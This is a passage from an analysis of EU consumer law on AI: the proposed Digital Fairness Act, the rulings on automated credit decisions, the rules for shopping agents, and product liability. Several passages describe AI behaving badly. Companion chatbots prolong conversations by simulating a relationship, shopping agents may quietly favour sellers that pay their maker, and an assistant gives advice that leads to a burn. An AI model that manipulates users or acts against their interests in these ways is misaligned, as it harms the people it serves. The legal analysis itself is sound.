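On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act, to replace the directive. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the name is misleading, because the act would also cover unfair practices in ordinary shops. The proposal would keep the directive's substance, including the blacklist, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the general clause, and add a chapter on digital practices. As a regulation, the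 act would apply directly and replace 27 sets of national rules.

Any breach of the new chapter would automatically be unfair, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An authority that proved the breach would not have to argue about professional diligence or the average consumer.

#### Manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, where the ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including shops that sell only their own goods and so are not platforms.

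It would also come with a list of ten banned dark patterns. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could add to the list without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this but want this power to cover the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops.

The reminder at eleven at night would not be on the list, since its claim about stock is true. The general ban in Article 10 might cover it, at least if it appeared in the shop's app. Under that ban, unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, an authority would not need to prove significant harm, but it would still have to persuade a court that sending the reminder at that hour is manipulation and not just good marketing.

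#### Personalised advertising and prices

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data such as health data. A shop could no longer use its guess that a customer is pregnant to show her advertisements for prams. But *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (Meineck, 2026) objects that advertisers could still sort people by whether they are poor or shop compulsively. It proposes banning all tracking and profiling for advertising and letting companies match advertisements to the content of a page instead. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's preferred option had included a broader ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which is missing from Article 12.

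Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm a consumer, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. A shop that charged customers who looked wealthy €66 for a €60 coat would not break Article 13. Existing law requires the shop to tell them that an automated system has personalised the price, but not to explain how it did so.

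Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also lets a shop that overcharges a confused elderly man say that it did not know he was vulnerable. That defence may be weaker if the shop's own profile labels him as careless with money.

The proposal would also change the definition of vulnerability to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues see this as recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's situation. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital-rights network EDRi, complains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that "being vulnerable is no longer enough". Both have a point, because a recent bereavement would count more clearly than it does now, but loneliness or tiredness might not be grave enough. These are the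 states that a sales algorithm can most easily detect and use.

#### Addictive design

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain interactions with AI. According to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese report on a leaked draft, these are interactions in which the AI prolongs conversations by simulating a relationship. This would partly address the emotional dependence that the Guidelines warned about and the AI Act largely ignored.

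*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) says that this proposal and the recently proposed KIDS Act, which aims to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. This proposal would also make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, so an authority could act against a companion chatbot that keeps users talking even if it sells them nothing.

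For adults, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people blamed the law. She also warns that a company could cite the switch to defend a design that is still manipulative.

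Her evidence includes the Commission's consultation, in which 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in. These respondents had chosen to take part and already wanted a law, so the figure is weak evidence about consumers in general. The argument about defaults is stronger. Somebody who cannot stop talking to a companion chatbot late at night is badly placed to look for a setting that turns off an addictive feature. An opt-in would protect him without any effort from him, though people who enjoy the feature would have to take a moment to turn it on.

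#### Fines and expected benefits

The Commission could investigate the most widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In cross-border cases, national authorities would keep their present powers, under which the maximum fine must be at least 4 per cent of turnover in the member states concerned.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers central enforcement the main reason for replacing the directive, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. This could matter a lot for AI, because one company may run the same chatbot in all 27 EU countries, and the Italian commitments bind DeepSeek only towards Italy's authority.

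The Commission estimates that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, a figure that Domínguez de Olazábal takes from the impact assessment. That is roughly €30 for each of about 450 million people. The figure includes the value of lost time, so it depends on how that time is valued. It also covers all the measures, from subscriptions to computer games, so the share due to AI could be small. The estimate assumes a level of compliance that the history of the 2005 directive gives some reason to doubt.

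#### Reactions

BEUC supported the plan the day before publication. Its director general, Agustín Reyna, said legislators must introduce "clear redlines" against websites that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. BEUC's member of the Expert Group had failed to get this kind of rule into the Guidelines. EDRi had wanted more. Its *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) called for a general duty of structural fairness and for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default.

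Academic commentators are fairly positive about the proposal. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the law professor Christoph Busch calls it the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years and thinks it fits well with existing laws. He praises the off switch but sees a gap in the rules on trial subscriptions, which would cover free trials but not those that cost a symbolic euro. Sibony and colleagues think the proposal turns many valuable ideas into law, but question its scope and coherence.

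According to BEUC, business organisations had joined consumer groups in calling for an update of the EU's cross-border enforcement rules, which is part of the same package. Lawyers at A&L Goodbody were less convinced that a Digital Fairness Act was needed. In February 2026, the Law Society of Ireland reports, they said the act might be partly duplicative and seemed to contradict the Commission's promise to simplify its rules.

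They are partly right. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design already, but adds that authorities have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments and that the practices spread anyway. A list of banned designs repeats some of the old law but is easier to enforce. The objection is stronger against the general ban in Article 10, which overlaps with the general clause and would need years of court decisions to become clear.

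#### Where the proposal stands

The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken their positions. The Parliament is likely to favour the rules on addictive design, since it called for such legislation in December 2023 (European Parliament, *Digital Fairness Act*). Where the Act overlaps with the Digital Services Act or the KIDS Act, those laws would take precedence.

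The Commission proposed that the rules apply 12 months after the Act enters into force. A post on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes this period as short, given how many websites and apps companies would have to redesign. Busch and colleagues cite a timeline under which the whole Act would bind companies by 2030 at the latest. Until then, consumers have the protection of the 2005 directive.

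## Automated decisions about consumers, and AI agents that buy for them

Under the Guidelines, a customer refused by an AI system should be able to get an explanation, reach someone who can overrule the system, and contest the result. The law on unfair commercial practices gives him little help, because it mainly concerns how traders persuade people to buy, and he already wants to buy. His binding rights come from data protection and credit law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) dates from 2016, so on this subject the Expert Group mostly restated rights that consumers already had.

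Consumers have also begun to use AI agents that make purchases for them. The rules for those agents are still only a proposal.

### When software alone decides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Guidelines do not define a "significant impact", but a recital of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

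A company may still leave such a decision to software, but only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. An online shop can therefore run its instalment score without a human in the loop, which the Guidelines also allow, but it must have someone available afterwards to step in if a customer asks.

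These decisions may use sensitive data, such as health data, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The shop's guess that a customer is pregnant is probably health data, even though software inferred it from her browsing, so the shop should keep it out of the score.

The word "solely" seems to leave an easy loophole, because a shop can argue that a person decided if an employee clicks "confirm" under each refusal.

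### SCHUFA: whose decision is it?

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a version of that argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a man credit because of his SCHUFA score. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023*, he asked for information about how the score worked and for data to be erased. SCHUFA had only calculated the score, and the lender had made the decision. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

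In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains that the judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their main reason, that consumers would otherwise fall into a gap in legal protection. The judges also noted that the bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. The law firm Michalsons adds that the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption permits such scoring.

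The ruling is good for consumers because its test depends on what happens to people with low scores, not on who signs the letter. But the CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Suppose a score marks 300 applicants a month as bad risks. A lender that refuses 297 of them clearly draws strongly on the score, while one whose staff accept 90 after reading the files may not. The case of a lender that accepts 20 could be argued either way.

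The case also involved three parties: a consumer, a lender and a credit agency. The online shop, by contrast, runs the score itself on software it bought. If an employee approves every refusal without reading it, an authority would probably treat that the same way, since the customer's position is the same.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much a company has to tell people about its method. That question came from Austria. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts what followed:

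- The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court and relied on its trade secrets.
- In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the company, which had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight.
- The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough, so she sued again.
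- The next court appointed an expert, who thought she should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to list other scores from the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU chose a different kind of explanation. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her only the algorithm is not a clear enough explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which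 weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

This is better for most customers than the expert's list, which few people could use. For example, a man refused because of someone else's debt would learn what to dispute. It works less well against discrimination, because a woman in a poor district would learn that her address counted against her only if the shop chose to mention it.

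The ruling is also stricter about very complex models than the Guidelines are. The Expert Group accepted audits and traceable records where nobody could explain a result, but the CJEU offered no such substitute. A shop that chooses a slightly more accurate model it cannot explain now takes a legal risk as well.

These rights can be slow to enforce. In the woman's case, which concerned a contract worth €120 a year, the CJEU ruled more than five years after she had won a final judgment.

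### A person to review refused credit

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, fills some of the gaps. Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer can obtain human intervention whenever the lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. BEUC had asked for this in 2019.

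Human intervention lets consumers get a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must also tell refused applicants that it used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the result. This notice may help more people than the other protections, because few customers would otherwise suspect that software had refused them.

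The directive covers many "buy now, pay later" offers, but not all. A shop that lets customers pay later is exempt if it charges no interest or fees, no third party provides the credit, and customers pay in full within 50 days of delivery. For large online sellers the limit is 14 days. The new rights therefore cover someone who pays for a coat over three months, but not someone who gets an extra month to pay from a small shop.

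Directive (EU) 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance, has applied since 19 June 2026. If a trader uses online tools such as a chatbot, the consumer can ask to deal with a person before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. This is firmer than the Guidelines, which call for a human alternative "where needed". But the rule generally does not apply where another EU law on the product has its own rules on explanations, as the consumer credit law does.

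### One refusal, step by step

Suppose that in December 2026 a man wants to buy a €480 washing machine from the online shop in six monthly instalments. The shop's assistant refuses because it has confused him with a debtor of the same name.

| What he does | Legal basis | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads in the refusal notice that software assessed him and that he can have a human assessment | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The notice is vague, or the credit is exempt |
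| Asks why, and which data the shop used | Article 18; GDPR, Article 15 | The shop lists general factors such as "payment history" |
| Says that the debt is not his and has it corrected | GDPR, Article 16 | The wrong entry is in another company's database |
| Asks a person to review the refusal | Article 18; GDPR, Article 22 | The employee repeats what the screen shows |
| Complains to the data protection authority or goes to court | GDPR, Articles 77 and 79 | It takes months or years |

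The AI Act's right to an explanation would add little, because he already has one under these laws.

If the shop answers properly, he could have his washing machine within days. Otherwise, he will probably buy one elsewhere and drop the matter. None of these laws entitles him to credit, and a reviewer who considers his case may still refuse it.

It is unclear how small a purchase must be before refusing it no longer significantly affects the customer, though the Austrian case concerned only €10 a month. The new directive also depends on national legislation, and if a member state is late in passing it, a customer cannot rely on the directive itself against a private shop. Neither law specifies how much time or authority the reviewer must have. The AI Act's rules on the staff who oversee high-risk systems should help, but they will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

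The biggest open question is when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. A shop with 10,000 applications a month can argue that customers expect an answer in seconds, and a customer can reply that an employee could have decided by the next day. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to settle this in the companies' favour, in a package on data law separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its version of Article 22 would list the cases in which companies may use automated decisions, and would allow them for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The change needs the approval of the Parliament and the Council. The refused man would keep his right to human intervention, but would find it much harder to argue that the shop should not have let software decide.

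### Agents that shop

Software has bought things for consumers for some time. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of devices that reorder printer ink. An AI agent can do much more, since it can search shops, compare products, choose one and pay for it.

People already use such agents. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a talk prepared for Nordic merchants, cites Meta's statement that shopping was the most common use of its agent Muse, with purchases averaging over $200. Ten million people in the US had downloaded the app within 40 days. Europeans may be more cautious. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research in which consumers seemed comfortable with advice from AI, but most were not ready to let an agent control their money. The two findings are compatible, because ten million people are a small part of the US population and those who download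 an agent are the most willing to use one.

An AI agent can buy the wrong size, miss a condition in the small print, or favour a shop that pays the agent's maker. The customer may not notice the favouritism if the product is what they asked for.

In 2025, Christoph Busch called for the Digital Fairness Act to cover AI agents explicitly, warning that it otherwise risked being out of date on arrival (Tamim, 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*). The Commission's proposal of November 2026 covers agents in Articles 26 and 27, and its impact assessment refers to his work (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). Busch has since praised the two articles as the most innovative part of the proposal. He is not an independent judge, but he is right that neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act regulates shopping agents.

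### Articles 26 and 27

The proposal defines an automated system as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without needing human intervention. The definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, and Dolejš reports a law firm's view that it could therefore include simple tools that follow fixed rules. A system is covered even if the user approves every purchase.

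Article 26 would apply to traders that offer these systems to consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains that these systems include independent agents that buy from many shops and retailers' own assistants. The online shop's assistant only recommends goods today, but if the shop let it place orders, the shop would have to follow Article 26.

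When a consumer first uses the agent, she would have to choose one of three settings:

- She confirms every contract the agent proposes.
- She confirms only some contracts, by criteria she sets, such as a maximum price.
- She confirms none, and the agent buys on its own.

The trader would have to provide settings that are easy to find and understand, confirm the consumer's choice on a durable medium such as an email, and let her change it at any time. When the agent asks for her approval, it would first have to show her the main information about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. Under the recitals, she would keep all her consumer rights even if the agent acts alone. For example, she would still have fourteen days to return a coat the agent bought online.

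Under the strictest rule, an agent whose provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. Suppose an agent can buy a suitable coat for €60 from one shop, or a similar one for €64 from another that pays a commission. If it proposes the €64 coat, it must disclose the commission and wait for the customer's answer. Busch, quoted by Dolejš, wants to keep agents from becoming "double agents".

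The lawyers at William Fry compare this to the loyalty a human agent owes a client. They point out that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to stop and ask each time, so companies would have a good reason to charge users directly. But people who can't afford a subscription would get the agent that keeps interrupting them, though they are also the people a biased purchase would hurt most.

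The rule is less clear for a retailer's own assistant, because the retailer profits from everything the assistant sells. If that is a conflict of interest, the assistant could never buy anything without asking, and the third setting would be meaningless for it. The recitals mention sponsored suggestions and a merchant's product preferences. This suggests a narrower reading, in which the shop would have to ask only when its assistant favours certain goods, such as the shop's own brand.

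Article 27 would ease the duties to provide information when software acts on both sides of a sale. This makes sense because software doesn't need a web page designed for people. But if the customer has also chosen not to confirm purchases, she may not see the details of a purchase until after it is made.

Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would cover an agent that bought a washing machine but not one that arranged a loan to pay for it.

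William Fry's lawyers report that in August 2026 a US federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent. The court held that, under the US law on computer fraud, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The European Commission likewise treats the agent as acting for the consumer.

### Three settings and three kinds of oversight

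The settings resemble the Guidelines' three forms of human oversight, but the overseer is now the customer and not the company's staff.

| Setting in Article 26 | Nearest form of oversight in the Guidelines | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every contract | Human in the loop | She sees each purchase, but not the offers the agent rejected |
| Confirm some contracts | Between in the loop and on the loop | She sets limits in advance, but nobody has to monitor what happens below them |
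| Confirm none | Human in command | She decides whether to use the agent, but may know little about how it chooses |

It makes sense to put the customer in charge of the agent, because it spends her money and she knows better than any employee whether she wants a coat. But the Guidelines were written for an overseer who could study the system, and the AI Act requires companies to train the people who oversee high-risk systems. The customer has no training and sees one purchase at a time. She could notice a coat in the wrong colour, but not that the agent chooses the more expensive of two identical coats a third of the time. Only the provider, or an authority with access to its records, could find that out.

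### Whether approval protects people who click through

The obvious objection to the first setting is that people will approve whatever appears on the screen, and research on other kinds of consent supports this. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked about 48,000 households' visits to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

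Politicians have made the same complaint about the proposed off switch for addictive features. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for her group, predicted that it would become a new "stupid cookie banner" (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). The social democrat Katarina Barley objected to shifting responsibility onto users. Their objections apply at least as well to agents, though neither was discussing them, since a customer chooses the setting for an addictive feature once but may have to approve purchases every day.

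Asked about addictive features, the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied that many adults like them and that the Commission wants to give users the choice. This reply is stronger for agents, because the customer chooses how often the agent interrupts her, and somebody has to decide what she wants to buy. Busch also defends the rules, arguing that consumers should keep control of automated purchases.

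There is also evidence that people read some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users ignored only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and fake websites, but 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. Akhawe and Felt concluded that a warning's design can make a large difference to whether users heed it. A request to approve a purchase is also shorter than a licence agreement, and shows the price the customer is about to pay.

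The number of requests probably matters as well. Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases a month for a customer, and two are mistakes: a €6 bottle of the wrong shampoo and a €140 pair of shoes in the wrong size. If she has to confirm all 40, she may well approve the shoes without looking. If she has to confirm only the four purchases above €50, she is much more likely to notice the mistake. She loses €6 on the shampoo, but that is little to pay for 36 fewer interruptions. The middle setting looks like the best choice for most people, provided that the agent suggests a sensible limit, though the provider will be tempted to suggest a high one.

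Approval matters most for purchases that the customer can't easily undo, and least for ordinary goods, which she can send back. The right of withdrawal does not cover a hotel room booked for particular dates, a concert ticket or a made-to-measure curtain. An agent could ask her to confirm these purchases whatever their price, but under the proposal the customer would have to think of requiring this herself.

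There is also a danger that the customer's click protects the company, because a provider whose agent proposed a bad purchase can answer that the customer approved it. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU looked past the lender's formal decision to what determined the outcome. Authorities could do the same with agents by asking providers how often customers reject a proposal and how long they take to decide. If customers approve 995 of every 1,000 purchases within two seconds, including ones they later return, the provider should not be able to treat their approval as a check on its agent.

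## Unsafe products and compensation for harm

A right to an explanation is of little use to someone already injured by a faulty product, who needs compensation and the product taken off the market. The Guidelines recommend a fallback plan and a way to obtain redress, but they give an injured customer no rights she can enforce.

Consumers get binding protection mainly from two EU laws. The General Product Safety Regulation is meant to keep dangerous goods out of shops, and the new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation.

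### How authorities judge whether a product is safe

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has applied since 13 December 2024. Its central rule is that businesses may supply consumers only with safe products. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers.

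The General Product Safety Regulation covers risks that more specific EU laws do not. EU rules on electrical and radio equipment already cover the danger that a connected heater overheats, so an authority would normally apply those. Suppose the online shop also sells an exercise mirror, a screen with a camera that watches people train and learns how hard to push them. The electrical rules deal with shocks and fires, so the danger that the mirror tells a 70-year-old man to do a lift that injures his back would probably fall under the general regulation.

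The authority would look at the mirror's design and instructions, the other products people connect to it, its cybersecurity, and the people likely to use it, especially children, older people and people with disabilities. It must also consider any "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" the mirror has. So a mirror that set sensible exercises when sold can still be dangerous if it is likely to learn to set excessive ones. But the authority cannot call a mirror dangerous merely because a competitor sells a safer one.

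Before the mirror goes on sale, its manufacturer must carry out an internal risk analysis and write technical documentation, which authorities can ask to see, as under the AI Act. If the mirror proves dangerous, an authority can order a recall, and customers can then generally choose between at least two of repair, replacement and a refund. The regulation does not require anyone to compensate the man for his back injury.

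### Whether the Guidelines can count as a measure of safety

Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a product that meets a published European standard is presumed safe for the risks the standard covers, though authorities can still act if they have evidence of danger. The AI Act has a similar presumption. Where no presumption applies, Article 8 of the General Product Safety Regulation lists other things authorities must take into account, and the Guidelines resemble several of them.

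| Element in Article 8 | Whether the Guidelines qualify |
|---|---|
| Commission guidelines on assessing product safety | No. The Commission welcomed the Guidelines but never adopted them as its own |
| Voluntary certification or similar outside checks | No. Companies check themselves |
| Codes of good practice on product safety in the sector | Probably not. The Guidelines cover all AI and are not a product safety code |
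| The state of the art, including opinions of recognised expert committees | Arguably, because the Commission appointed the Expert Group |
| Reasonable consumer expectations of safety | Only indirectly, for example if a manufacturer advertises that it follows them |

The Guidelines are most likely to count under the regulation's reference to expert committees. However, the regulation treats such opinions as part of the state of the art and technology, and the Guidelines contain little technical knowledge. For example, they describe fallback plans only in general terms. An authority could cite them for the view that a mirror should stop adding weight when it cannot reliably assess a user's posture, but a sports doctor's report on back injuries would be more persuasive.

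A manufacturer might also cite the Guidelines in its defence. Where the risks call for it, its technical documentation must list the Article 8 elements the manufacturer applied, including which parts if it did not apply them in full. An inspector could then check a vague claim of trustworthy AI against what the manufacturer did.

### Liability without fault

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces one from 1985. Under both, an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The person needs to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

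The new rules cover products first placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The directive originally covered only products from after 9 December, and the old directive covered only those from before 9 December, so neither would have applied to a product launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap in May 2026. If a manufacturer delivered a heater to a wholesaler in November 2026, the old rules apply even if a customer buys it in 2027, and the customer will probably not know the delivery date.

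Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product. The new directive settles this by including software in its definition of a product. According to its recitals, this applies whether the software is on a device or accessed over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

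A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not excuse the manufacturer of a dangerous heater.

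The directive covers death and injury, damage to property other than the product itself, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work. Injury now expressly includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. This could help users of companion chatbots, but they would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and had caused the illness. That is difficult if the user was already lonely before using it.

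### A burn from an AI-controlled heater

Suppose the shop sells a €120 heater whose AI learns when its owner is at home and adjusts the temperature. In the second winter, the manufacturer sends an update, after which the software no longer keeps the casing below its temperature limit. A woman burns her forearm, and the heater ruins her carpet and laptop. The table shows what she could recover if she won her case in a country whose old law deducted €500 from claims for property damage.

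| Loss | Amount | 1985 directive | New directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs not covered by insurance | €900 | €900 | €900 |
| Lost wages | €2,400 | €2,400 | €2,400 |
| Pain and suffering, if national law compensates it | €3,000 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Therapy for a medically recognised anxiety disorder | €1,500 | Uncertain | €1,500 |
| Carpet and laptop | €900 | €400 | €900 |
| Recovery of family photographs from the laptop | €400 | Probably nothing | €400 |
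| The heater itself | €120 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | €9,220 | €6,700, or €8,200 with the therapy | €9,100 |

To recover the price of the heater, she would have to claim against the shop under sales law. The new directive has no €500 threshold for property damage. BEUC's *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products* lists this change among the main improvements for consumers. It matters most for small claims. If the heater had only ruined a €300 carpet, she would have got nothing before and could now claim the full €300.

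These totals assume that she wins, but under the 1985 directive she might well have lost. A manufacturer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, and this heater was safe for a year, until the update. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by software, updates or a failure to supply necessary safety updates, provided that these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates to a heater has that control.

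### What the injured person has to prove

The woman cannot inspect the heater's software, and the 1985 directive did not oblige the manufacturer to show her anything. Under the new one, her case could go like this:

1. She gives the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a doctor's report, photographs of the heater and the date of the update.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the update. It can take steps to protect trade secrets, and can require the manufacturer to present technical material in an understandable form.
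3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the heater was defective. It also does so if she shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage, if the damage is typical of such a defect. Burns are typical of overheating.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption, for example by showing that the injured person had taped over a sensor. Its liability may also be reduced if the injured person was partly at fault.

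The man with the exercise mirror has a harder case, because something else, such as gardening, could have caused his back injury. He can use a further rule for people who face excessive difficulties in proving their claim, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If he shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume it. Manufacturers will dispute what counts as "excessive" and "likely".

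A rough calculation shows why the rules on proof matter more than the longer list of losses. Suppose the woman had a 30 per cent chance of winning €6,700 under the old rules and has a 70 per cent chance of winning €9,100 under the new ones. Before legal costs, the average value of her claim rises from about €2,000 to about €6,400. If only the list of losses had changed, it would have risen to about €2,700. Covington (2025), a law firm, expects the new directive to lead to more claims.

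Not following the Guidelines does not trigger any presumption, because they are not mandatory. But the court could order the manufacturer to disclose its completed assessment list. If the manufacturer gave the heater 1 out of 4 for technical robustness and noted that it had no fallback plan, the woman's lawyer could use both facts in court, even though the self-assessment had no consequences when the company made it. The drawback is that lawyers may advise companies to fill in the list vaguely, or not at all.

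### Who has to pay

The new directive also makes it harder for companies to avoid liability by blaming one another. The woman can sue the heater's manufacturer, and also the company that made the defective software if the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. Courts can hold each of them liable for the full amount and leave them to divide the cost. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU or, if there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the heater.

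If she cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, she can ask the shop to name one, or its own supplier. The shop is liable as a distributor if it fails to do so within a month. No contract term can exclude or limit the liability. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. Her claim normally expires ten years after the heater came onto the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. These rules are close to what BEUC asked for in 2019.

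### Which countries have passed the new rules

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their national versions of the directive. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

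Germany has since become ready too. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and that it was officially published on 27 October. In Austria, public consultation on a ministry's draft had ended, but by 4 December the government had still not put a bill to parliament.

As with the Consumer Credit Directive, if a country misses the deadline, nobody there can rely on the directive against a private company, though judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The injured woman could try to claim her loss from the state because it was late, but few people would do that for a loss as small as a scorched laptop.

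Some differences will remain even after every country has implemented the directive. Finland does not let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany generally does, which could matter for AI that behaves in ways nobody foresaw. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower bar than "excessive difficulties", which may go further than the directive allows.

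### When the danger is a wrong answer

Now suppose the heater works perfectly and its instructions warn against covering it. A customer asks the shop's AI assistant whether she can dry a wet coat on the heater, and it tells her she can. The coat catches fire and burns her.

The heater is not defective, so she would have to argue that the assistant is. The assistant is software, and therefore a product. According to the recitals, "information is not, however, to be considered a product", and liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The software company would say that its assistant supplied information, as a book on home safety does.

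A ruling under the old directive supports the company. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice concerned the use of horseradish and did not affect the safety of the newspaper itself.

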